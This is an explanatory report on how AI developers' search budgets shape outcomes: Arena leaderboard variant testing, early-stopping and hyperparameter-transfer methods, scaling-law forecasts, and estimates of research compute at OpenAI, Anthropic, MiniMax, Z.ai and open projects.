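What Arena users prefer can differ from general quality, and a developer can train for it. A developer that serves its own model sees every prompt the Arena sends to that model, so it gets more data by entering more variants and appearing in more matchups. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in 34 percent of matchups, whereas the startup Reka's model never appeared in more than 3.3 percent. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

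To find out how much such data helped, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times, varying the amount of Arena data but not the amount of training. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts, using another AI model as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena prompts | Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
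|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. Arena objected that the experiment showed nothing about the real ranking because no human had judged the answers. Singh and colleagues had chosen the test prompts because results on them closely track Arena's ranking, with a correlation of 98.6 percent. That correlation might be weaker for models trained on Arena data, so it is uncertain how much the model would gain in human votes. Some gain is plausible, since about 7 percent of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

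Meta had already shown that a developer could tailor a model to the Arena. In April 2025 the Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They added the public version of Llama 4 to the ranking and promised new rules.

### What the operators changed

Arena denied favoring large developers. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as Arena's systems could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Even when the same rules apply to everyone, a developer with dozens of finished variants to submit has an advantage.

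The operator, then called LMArena (2025), revised its policy on May 27, 2025. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the model's score would be marked "provisional" until it received 2,000 votes after release. The operator also promised to publish a list of retired models and, from July, all the votes behind the public ranking. If the score pools old and new votes, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point inflation to about 7 points.

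Arena's later rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, extend the preliminary label to any model that its developer tested anonymously before release. Under Arena's (2026) rules, last updated on April 30, a developer that wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if they differ. But Arena still lets each developer test several variants and shares their results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and cap the number of variants, suggesting three at a time.

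### More tries or better measurements

A developer with more money can run more trials, which increases the luck in the winning score, or measure each configuration more carefully, which reduces it. Averaging the scores from r runs of a configuration with different seeds cuts the noise variance from e² to e²/r. The table applies the formulas with s = e = 1, first to 100 runs and then to three ways of allocating 1,000 runs.

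| Configurations × runs of each | True gain of the winner | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 100 × 10 | 2.39 | 0.24 |
| 250 × 4 | 2.52 | 0.63 |

With ten times the budget, a developer gains more by repeating the same 100 configurations ten times than by trying 1,000 configurations once, and a mixture of the two does best. With 100 runs, the best choice is to run 50 configurations twice each, for a true gain of 1.84 standard deviations. When both developers divide their runs well, the larger budget adds 0.69 standard deviations of quality, close to the 0.73 it would add without noise. A developer that compared its highest score with its rivals' would see a different and less reliable gap.

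Repeated training runs do not help when the noise comes from the test, because every run faces the same tasks. Reducing that noise takes a larger test, and Xu and colleagues calculate that halving the overstatement of the winner's score requires about four times as many tasks. Rescoring the winner on new tasks gives an unbiased score, but it does not recover a better configuration that the first test ranked too low. On the Arena, users supply the votes and the operator decides how often each model appears, so a developer can add variants more easily than it can add votes for each one. Developers can also pay for measurement, and Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

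## What a trial costs and how it is made cheaper

A developer can run more trials on the same budget if each one costs less. The developer of the imaginary 10-billion-parameter model ran its trials at a twentieth of full size, for about $5,000 each instead of $2 million. Each smaller run is a proxy, an experiment meant to predict the result of a more expensive one. The saving is worthwhile only if the configurations that perform best at the small scale also perform best at the large one.

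### Stopping weak trials early

A developer can recognize many bad configurations long before training ends. In successive halving, the developer starts many configurations, trains each one briefly, discards the worst and trains the rest for longer. The developer can discard any fraction, not only half. One schedule in *Hyperband* (2016) starts with 81 configurations and discards two thirds of the remaining ones after each round.

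| Round | Configurations | Units of training each | Units used in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The search uses 405 units, about a sixteenth of the 81 × 81 = 6,561 units needed to train all 81 configurations to the end. If the developer saves the partly trained models and resumes the survivors where they stopped, the total falls to 297 units. At full size, the imaginary developer would pay $162 million for 81 complete trials and about $10 million for the 405-unit schedule. The schedule would still cost five times as much as the final pretraining run, so in practice the developer would combine early stopping with smaller models.

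The main risk is that a good configuration starts slowly and is dropped in the first round. *An Asymptotically Optimal Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020) explains that, with a fixed budget, the developer must choose between training many configurations a little and training a few a lot. The Hyperband method hedges by running five schedules. The most aggressive starts 81 configurations with 1 unit of training each, and the most cautious gives 5 configurations the full 81 units each. Together the five use 1,701 units, about four times as much as the most aggressive one alone. The hedge may not be worth the extra compute. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) report in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* that the most aggressive schedules did best in earlier tests, and their software leaves out the cautious ones by default.

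Language models need more care, because the best learning rate depends on how long training lasts. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, tested 4,842 ways of lowering the learning rate over a run, at five run lengths. The best schedule for a short run never matched the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one. They also found that the best learning rate falls roughly with the square root of the training length. By that rule, the best learning rate for a run with 1/81 of the training is nine times too high for the full run, so a developer that ignores this will keep the wrong configurations in round one.

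### Searching in parallel

Successive halving wastes time when many machines share the work, because no trial can start round two until the slowest trial of round one has finished. Li, Jamieson and colleagues removed this wait with ASHA, an asynchronous version that promotes a configuration as soon as it ranks near the top of those that have finished the same round. If no configuration is ready for promotion, the idle machine starts a new random one. They expect only about √n mistaken promotions among n configurations, which is 1 percent of the configurations when n is 10,000.

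In one test on image classifiers, ASHA needed about 700 minutes on one machine to reach a target error rate and under 25 minutes on 25 machines. On an easier task, 25 machines were only ten times as fast as one, since a few hundred configurations were enough to find a good one. With 500 machines, Li and colleagues tuned a language model and found good settings in about the time it takes to train a single model. The best result also beat the published one for the same architecture, with a perplexity of 76.6 against 78.4. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

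Running trials in parallel saves time but not compute, so it mostly helps developers with many chips. In the 81-configuration schedule, a developer with one machine needs 297 units of time even if it resumes the surviving trials. A developer with 81 machines needs only 81, the time it takes to fully train the final survivor. It can complete more than three searches, each building on the last, while the other developer completes one. When researchers learn from earlier trials, extra rounds of search can help more than extra trials within a round.

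Adding machines shortens the search further only if the developer splits each run across several chips, which becomes less efficient as the number of chips grows. For one large image model, Li and colleagues estimated that keeping efficiency at 75 percent or higher would limit each run to 16 chips.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and its training data. Lourie and colleagues use the most common form, which in simplified notation is

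L = ε + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

Here p is the number of parameters, d is the number of training tokens, and ε is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The developer fits the constants to small runs and then calculates the loss of a large one. Since compute c is proportional to p × d, the best division of a compute budget between parameters and data gives

L − ε ∝ c^(−ab/(a+b))

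If a and b are both 0.3, the exponent is −0.15, and using 400 times the compute reduces avoidable loss by a factor of about 2.5. To compare two architectures, the developer fits a curve to each and checks which curve is lower at the size it plans to train.

These forecasts can be accurate. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a developer that predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of its compute. In *ArchSpace* (2026), a scaling law predicted the loss of runs about 13 times longer than those used to fit it, with an average error of about 1 percent. However, all the recipes in that test had final losses within 1 percent of the best one. With forecasts this accurate, a developer can estimate how good its model will be, but may not be able to choose among several good recipes. The recipe with the lowest loss also did not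 have the highest benchmark score.

A wrong extrapolation can be expensive. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded from scaling experiments that developers should increase parameters much faster than data. Lourie and colleagues recount that developers consequently trained GPT-3 and other early language models on too little text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices such as how to count parameters and how long to raise the learning rate at the start of training, which distort the results of small runs more than those of large ones.

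Lourie and colleagues get accurate scaling laws from small models after thorough tuning, but they warn that small errors compound when a developer extrapolates. They prefer to use small runs to learn which of two designs improves faster with scale. They tested this approach on where a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, should place the layers that rescale its internal values, a question the field took years to settle. Their small experiments showed that placing those layers before each main operation works better as models grow, which the field also concluded.

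### Copying settings from a small model

A developer also needs good hyperparameters for the large model, and copying them from a small one often fails. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang et al., 2022) varied the width (the number of values each layer passes on) of a simple image classifier from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten, and the best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results on the widest.

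This happens because a wide layer adds up more numbers than a narrow one. Suppose a layer adds n random numbers that average zero and have a typical size of 1, then multiplies the sum by a constant c, and the network works best when the result has a typical size of 2. The sum has a typical size of √n, so the best c is 2/√n, which is 0.2 when n is 100 and 0.02 when n is 10,000. A c tuned on the small network would be ten times too large for the large one. If the developer instead writes c as α/√n and tunes α, the best α is 2 in both cases.

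Maximal update parametrization, or μP, applies this idea to a whole network. It scales each layer's initial values and learning rate according to width, so that a training step changes every layer's output by a similar amount at any width. In the tuning method, μTransfer, developers set up the large model in μP, tune a small version of it, and copy the settings to the large model.

Yang and colleagues tested μTransfer on a translation model with 40 million parameters. For the same compute, they could try 5 configurations on the full model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 with μTransfer and 35.00 with direct tuning, and the 25th-percentile scores were 35.27 and 33.62. Trying more configurations on a smaller model thus mainly protected against a bad search. Without μP, training the full model with settings copied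 from the smaller one failed completely.

In their largest test, they tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 using a model 168 times smaller. The search took 7 percent as much compute as pretraining the large model once. The result outperformed the original 6.7-billion-parameter model overall and roughly matched the original 13-billion-parameter one, though it did worse on some tasks. The new model also used a different form of attention (the operation that relates each token to the ones before it) and more precise arithmetic, so the improvement can't be credited to tuning alone. Some settings do not transfer from small models to large ones, particularly those that prevent a model from memorizing its training data.

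A trial can differ from the final run in length as well as width. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, combined μP with extrapolation over training length to choose a learning rate for a model that the Korean company Kakao trained on 10 trillion tokens. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 17 billion of 155 billion. The researchers trained a quarter-width version five times, at different learning rates, for about 500 billion tokens each. Every 10 billion tokens, they fitted a curve to the losses and found the learning rate at its lowest point. That rate fell steadily as training went on, and extending the trend to 10 trillion tokens gave 0.000385.

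The final run took about 98 times as much compute as the five small ones together. It trained smoothly and produced a competitive model, but Kim and colleagues did not have the budget for full-size runs at other learning rates, so nobody knows whether 0.000385 was the best.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues, at Apple, used small trials for a much finer search. They tuned separate hyperparameters for different parts of a model with 50 million parameters. Models with a single shared set needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. When they copied the detailed settings to a run with about 600 times the compute, the advantage shrank to 1.32 times. They do not know whether the copying was imperfect or the gain fades with scale. In either case, a developer that judged the search by its small trials would have greatly overestimated the gain at scale.

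Developers can also skip some trials by using published formulas. *Predictable Scale* (2025) gives one for the best learning rate and batch size (the number of tokens the model processes before each update). But formulas can disagree. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) fitted a formula to trials of models with 5 and 10 billion parameters and got a learning rate of 0.00051. The formula from another developer's model, Laguna, gave about 0.00032 after a rough conversion between training schedules. The AliceAI formula also changed considerably with the text used to measure the loss.

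### Testing data on small models

Choosing training data with small models requires further precautions. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) uses more than 20,000 runs to compare how small and large models rank the same data mixtures. The correlation between the rankings, where 1 would mean the same order, was below 0.75 with the usual learning rates and rose above 0.92 when the small models used much lower ones. A small developer could adopt this fix for free once it was public.

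A small trial may also fail to show whether repeating text helps or hurts. Suppose the imaginary 15-trillion-token run uses a valuable 1-trillion-token collection five times. A trial with a twentieth of the tokens would need only 250 billion tokens from the collection, so it would not repeat any of it. Reflection AI therefore limits the data available to its small runs so that they repeat text as the final run will. In this example, the small run would use 50 billion tokens from the collection five times.

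### Automated architecture search

Before large language models arrived, researchers had already run searches that used a great deal of compute and then quickly reduced the amount needed. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network to design others. The designing network proposed an architecture, received that architecture's accuracy as a reward, and adjusted its next proposals. The search for an image classifier trained 12,800 architectures on 800 chips. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, gives the running time as two weeks, though other accounts give up to four. The shorter time comes to about 269,000 chip-hours, or 21 per architecture.

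The winning model made errors on 3.65 percent of CIFAR-10 images, only 0.09 percentage points better than the previous best comparable model. The search did better on a language task, where it found a component that lowered perplexity by 3.6 from the previous best.

Two years later, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, cut the computation needed for the search about a thousandfold. They treated all candidate architectures as parts of one large network, so each candidate could reuse parameters already trained for others instead of being trained from scratch. Their best architecture had an error rate of 2.89 percent, close to the 2.65 percent of a leading design found by training every candidate separately.

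It was less clear how much the clever search contributed. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) found that random search with early stopping did at least as well as the method of Pham and colleagues on both standard tasks tested, and that random search did better still when candidates shared parameters. It also found that nobody could exactly reproduce any of the published searches it surveyed, and that most papers reported only the best architecture from what was presumably a single search. By contrast, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) had found that a learned search beat random search by more than 1 percentage point for the same number of architectures, though it scored them after only 20 passes through the training data.

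Random search can do well when people have already narrowed the range of designs to good ones. Most of the remaining saving came from early stopping and shared parameters, which anyone could learn about from the papers.

### Improvements that appear only at scale

Some improvements are cheap to discover. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute for all the models in the original paper's experiments and recorded the hardware. Researchers limited to either the compute that trained GPT-2 or eight Nvidia H100 chips could still have developed about half the innovations. At $2 per chip-hour, eight chips cost about $12,000 a month. A quarter needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though some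 of those needed many chips for testing.

However, among such innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount rose 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If the trend continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would need about 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the imaginary developer's whole pretraining run. Barnett leaves out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale and everything that companies keep secret, so finding these innovations took more compute than he counts.

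A discovery made with little compute may still be most useful to developers with a lot of it. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguish compute-independent advances, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt until the model is large. They measure both by compute-equivalent gain, the same kind of compute ratio that Reflection AI uses to score its trials. They estimate from published results that the transformer gave a gain of 20 to 50 times and mixture of experts 7 to 11 times, both compute-dependent. Two compute-independent advances, layer normalization (a way of rescaling a model's internal values) and rotary embeddings (a way of encoding word order), each gave a gain of about 1.7 times.

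They then tested several changes on language models of about 50 and 110 million parameters. A value below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster implementation of attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
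| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two changes simplify attention to save memory or computation. Hugging Face's rule that a change which hurts a small model is safe to discard would have eliminated both at 50 million parameters. The experiment is weak evidence that they help at larger scale, since neither scored above 1 even in the larger model. Sparse attention's score is puzzling, because its loss in the larger model was lower than the baseline's, which should have given a value of at least 1. The supposedly compute-independent gains fell by up to half as the model doubled in size. Sanderson and colleagues tested only two sizes with short training runs, so their experiment is better evidence that results change with scale than of which changes belong in which group.

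*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. The researchers started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations on small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that untested innovations added less than another tenfold. The gains also overlapped, so the combined improvements delivered a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

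They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the earlier standard architecture for language, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They estimate that it would need 77 times as much at the compute levels of 2017. Extrapolating to 2023, they reconstructed a total gain of 3,360 times. The transformer and the correction to Kaplan's scaling rule together account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The exact share is uncertain because it relies on extrapolation from models of at most 29 million parameters.

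The transformer shows why Barnett's result and this one are compatible. Barnett estimates that its inventors used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips, less than one twenty-thousandth of the compute in the imaginary developer's pretraining run. A small team could discover it, but larger models benefited more from it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with more compute more than it has helped smaller ones.

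### Who gains from cheaper trials

Large and small developers use the same methods to make trials cheaper, so the number of trials each can run grows by the same factor. If scores have a normal tail, this slowly narrows the gap between their best results. For example, if one developer could afford 100 trials and a rival 1,000, making trials 16 times cheaper without making them less reliable shrinks the gap from 0.73 to about 0.6 standard deviations. With an exponential tail the gap stays the same, and with a power-law tail it widens.

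Results from hyperparameter tuning seem to approach a ceiling, so reducing the compute per trial helps small developers more than large ones. μTransfer strengthens this effect because the model used for tuning can stay the same size as the final model grows. The search that took 7 percent of the compute for the 6.7-billion-parameter model would take 0.07 percent for a run with 100 times as much compute, if the settings transferred that far. A small developer can run the same search, and a large developer would gain little from using more compute on hyperparameters.

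New architectures and training methods are different, because a developer must check whether their gains hold at larger sizes. Reflection AI tests every change to its pretraining recipe on a series of models from about 300 million to 6 billion parameters, and looks at how the gain changes with size, before using it in a model with 23 billion active parameters. A developer that can afford only the smaller models in that series cannot see whether the trend continues, so it may reject a change that would have helped at larger sizes or adopt one whose benefit is about to disappear. The mistake may matter little if its own final model is also small, but the developer will fall further behind a rival that can train at the size where the change helps, even if the two are equally good at searching.

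## What developers spend on search

The number of trials a developer can run depends on its search budget and the cost of each trial. No large developer publishes its search budget, but analysts can put a ceiling on it by subtracting the cost of a company's final training runs from its spending on research compute. The remainder is only a ceiling because it also pays for synthetic data, basic research and models the company never releases.

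### Final runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

Denain and Wu made this calculation for OpenAI and for two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and Z.ai. The last column is the ceiling.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $109 million |
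| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $189 million |

OpenAI's total comes from documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute that year and $1 billion for research compute, which was only that year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI, which made the original OpenAI estimate, assumed the cost was spread over two years and so counted $2 billion of research compute. It added this to the training compute because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes training from research. If the cost were spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs would fall to 8 percent. The documents relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024.

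GPT-4.5 was the largest item in the estimate of OpenAI's spending on final training runs. Epoch AI knew more about the chips used to train it than about the FLOP, so it multiplied three ranges: 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric mean of each range gives about $390 million, out of roughly $480 million for all of OpenAI's final runs. The low values give $130 million and the high values give $1.2 billion. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the FLOP and converted them to dollars. Some of those estimates are very uncertain. The one for Sora Turbo, a video model, ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

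MiniMax and Z.ai published their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Because a company pays for a model months before releasing it, Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later. To estimate the uncertainty in the result, they converted the FLOP for those models to dollars 50,000 times, each time drawing a different plausible price and utilization. Within each draw, they used the same price and utilization for every model because both depend mostly on the market. So an error in either shifts all the costs in the same direction and does not average out.

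The figures for the two start-ups have further weaknesses. One MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That figure is too low because Denain and Wu could not remove the research behind Hailuo from MiniMax's total. The total may also be too low, since Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending assigns almost the same amount, $142 million, to only the first nine months of 2025. If that is right, MiniMax's share is lower than 22.6 percent. Z.ai's total covers only the compute it bought from outside suppliers, not the hardware it owns.

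These errors could easily change the order of the three companies, but they are unlikely to change the main finding that final runs account for less than half of research compute. Final runs would have had to cost $2.5 billion, about five times the estimate, to reach half of OpenAI's total.

### From dollars to calculations

Experiments account for a smaller share of a developer's calculations than of its research spending because they keep chips less busy than final runs do. Suppose final runs take 10 percent of the spending and reach 25 percent utilization, while experiments take the rest and reach only 12.5 percent. Each dollar spent on experiments then buys half as many FLOP as a dollar spent on final runs, and final runs account for 18 percent of the calculations.

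During reinforcement learning, a model spends most of its time generating attempts at tasks, which keeps chips much less busy than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning in their main text, but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. This difference changes the estimated cost of the same training by a factor of two to three. As developers use more reinforcement learning in their final runs, the utilization of those runs should fall toward that of experiments.

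The price of compute also varies over time and with contract terms. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a search budget that grew by 30 percent over that period paid for about the same number of chip-hours. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5 billion for short-term commitments at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, according to the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体 in *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026).

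### Anthropic's filing and disclosures

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to list its shares gives more recent figures for a large developer. Its compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Serving customers therefore cost less than $3 billion, and if the rest was all research compute, Anthropic spent about $6 billion or more on it in six months, which is more than OpenAI spent in all of 2024.

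Press reports suggest a slightly smaller research share for 2025. Based on these reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference, so research took about 60 percent. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI spent nearly three quarters of its compute budget on research in 2024 and about half in 2025.

Anthropic and OpenAI count compute spending differently, which affects the comparison. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their clouds, and Anthropic pays for the chips that run it there. When Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for its own customers, OpenAI did not pay for the chips. Epoch AI estimates that serving Claude to the cloud companies' customers took roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Under OpenAI's accounting, Anthropic's total would exclude that compute, and research would be a larger share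 of the rest.

Anthropic has also published a breakdown of its research compute for one week, July 13 to 20, 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6 percent and research driven by AI systems about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These are shares of Anthropic's research compute, not of all its compute, and neither separates trials from final training runs. The week may also be unrepresentative, because a large training run can occupy many chips for months and then free them all at once.

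A December 2026 statement by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives an idea of how much of this research compute final runs take. Kaplan published the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and he credited rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification on social media cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

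Performing 10²⁶ FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chips costs about $225 million at $2 per chip-hour and 25 percent utilization. Denain and Wu's full ranges of price and utilization give $120 million to $560 million. Five models at that limit would cost about $1.1 billion, less than a fifth of the $6 billion or more that Anthropic apparently spent on research compute in half a year. The five-model estimate is approximate because Anthropic trains largely on Amazon's and Google's chips, and it would be higher if reinforcement learning made up much of the computation.

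The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, suggests that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably took more, and guesses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5. By the same conversion, that is about $675 million. Even so, Anthropic seems to spend most of its research compute on something other than the models it releases, as OpenAI does.

### DeepSeek-V3 and open projects

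In early 2025 many commentators quoted $5.6 million as the cost of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that competed with much more expensive American ones. DeepSeek had calculated the figure in its technical report by multiplying the roughly 2.8 million chip-hours used in the final run, from pretraining through post-training, by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The report stated that the total excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

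A rival that knew the recipe might have trained a similar model for about $5.6 million, but DeepSeek also had to pay for finding the recipe. If its final run took the same share of research compute as final runs did at MiniMax or Z.ai, the research compute for the model cost $25 million to $45 million in total. This estimate is rough because the shares at those two companies cover a year's work on many models.

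Open projects publish more about their experiments. The main training run for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 used 63 percent of that project's compute. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes the data and code behind its OLMo models, reported in 2025 that its development work had about half the environmental footprint of its training runs. If footprint is proportional to compute, OLMo's training runs used about two thirds of the total compute.

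These shares are far above the 10 to 23 percent at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, but the two sets of figures measure slightly different things. The Hugging Face figure covers one project that started from published designs, while OpenAI's covers everything the company tried in a year, including work for models it had not yet released. A project that reports only its own experiments also leaves out the earlier work that taught its team what to try.

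### Budgets across developers

The next table compares yearly budgets where they are available. The two smallest entries use a price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Developer | Period | Research compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion |
| Anthropic | 2025 | about $4.1 billion |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 only | one project | about $0.9 million |
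| A research group with one eight-chip server | one year | about $0.14 million |

OpenAI's figure is half of the $16.3 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. The last row is a calculation rather than a survey of universities, and it assumes that the eight-chip machine Barnett used as a hardware limit runs all year. Matching OpenAI's research compute in 2024 would take about 36,000 of these machines.

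Annual bills can give a misleading ranking when companies are growing at different speeds. Anthropic reportedly spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's data center power at about three quarters of OpenAI's at the end of that year. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year and that it rents many chips that are cheaper than Nvidia's. The filing supports the first explanation, since Anthropic spent $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025, only about a third of the $6.8 billion reported for the year.

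The number of trials also grows more slowly than the budget, because developers with larger budgets usually train larger models. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was 35 times MiniMax's, but its final runs also cost about 15 times as much. If each trial takes one four-hundredth of the compute in the final runs, as in the imaginary developer's plan, and all compute outside the final runs goes to trials, OpenAI could run about 3,800 trials, Z.ai 2,900, MiniMax 1,400 and Hugging Face 230. With a normal tail, OpenAI's expected best configuration would be only about 0.3 standard deviations better than MiniMax's and 0.8 better than Hugging Face's.

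Those numbers assume that trials grow with the final model. If every developer could use trials of the same small size, OpenAI could run about 41 times as many as MiniMax, the ratio of their spending outside final runs. With a normal tail, its expected lead would then be about 0.9 standard deviations. Tuning hyperparameters with μTransfer comes close to this case, while testing new architectures is closer to the case where trials grow with the final model. OpenAI would also learn things from its larger trials that MiniMax could not, and neither count of trials includes this.

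### Chips that do no research

Google DeepMind gets only some of Google's chips and uses only some of those for research. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, though some of that half runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers.

If DeepMind divided its 1.58 million H100-equivalents evenly between research and inference, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, it used about 0.8 million for research, or 16 percent of Google's total. An even split gives OpenAI nearly 0.9 million for research. By this rough measure the two had similar research budgets, even though Google owned almost three times as many chips as OpenAI used.

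Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Outside analysts estimated that in mid-2025 it split its compute roughly evenly between advanced AI and the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements. The recommendation systems need this much compute partly because they are now large transformers themselves. Later in 2025, Meta gave its AI laboratory higher priority and began renting chips from other companies, so the laboratory's share has probably grown.

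These estimates are also uncertain because it is unclear which research to count. Epoch AI tries to count only advanced AI and basic research for Google and Meta, but it does not know how much of DeepMind's research supports Google's search, advertising and other established products. Meta could also learn something about language models by improving a recommendation model, since both use transformers.

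### How much of research compute is search

Even a precise figure for research compute would not be enough to determine the search budget, because some of that compute is hard to classify. The large de-risking runs before GPT-4.5 clearly count as search, because OpenAI used them to test choices for the final run. Generating synthetic data counts if the developer trains a model on each of several data sets to compare them, but not if it generates a trillion tokens for the final run by a method it has already chosen. An unreleased model may have been a full-size trial that lost to another model, or a finished product that the company kept for itself.

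Three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability, according to Radar Digital. The improvement therefore came mostly from post-training, where developers also have to choose tasks, scoring rules and training lengths. There is no published figure for how much they spend testing those choices.

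OpenAI's figures for 2024 don't show how much of the $4.5 billion spent outside final runs went to trials. If a quarter did, the search budget was $1.1 billion, and if three quarters did, it was $3.4 billion. In the example with trials of one four-hundredth size, those budgets would buy about 940 and 2,800 trials. With a normal tail, the larger budget improves the expected best configuration by only 0.3 standard deviations. With the power-law tail of exponent 3, it raises the best score by about 44 percent. The uncertainty about how OpenAI divided its research compute therefore matters much more if rare, exceptional configurations exist.

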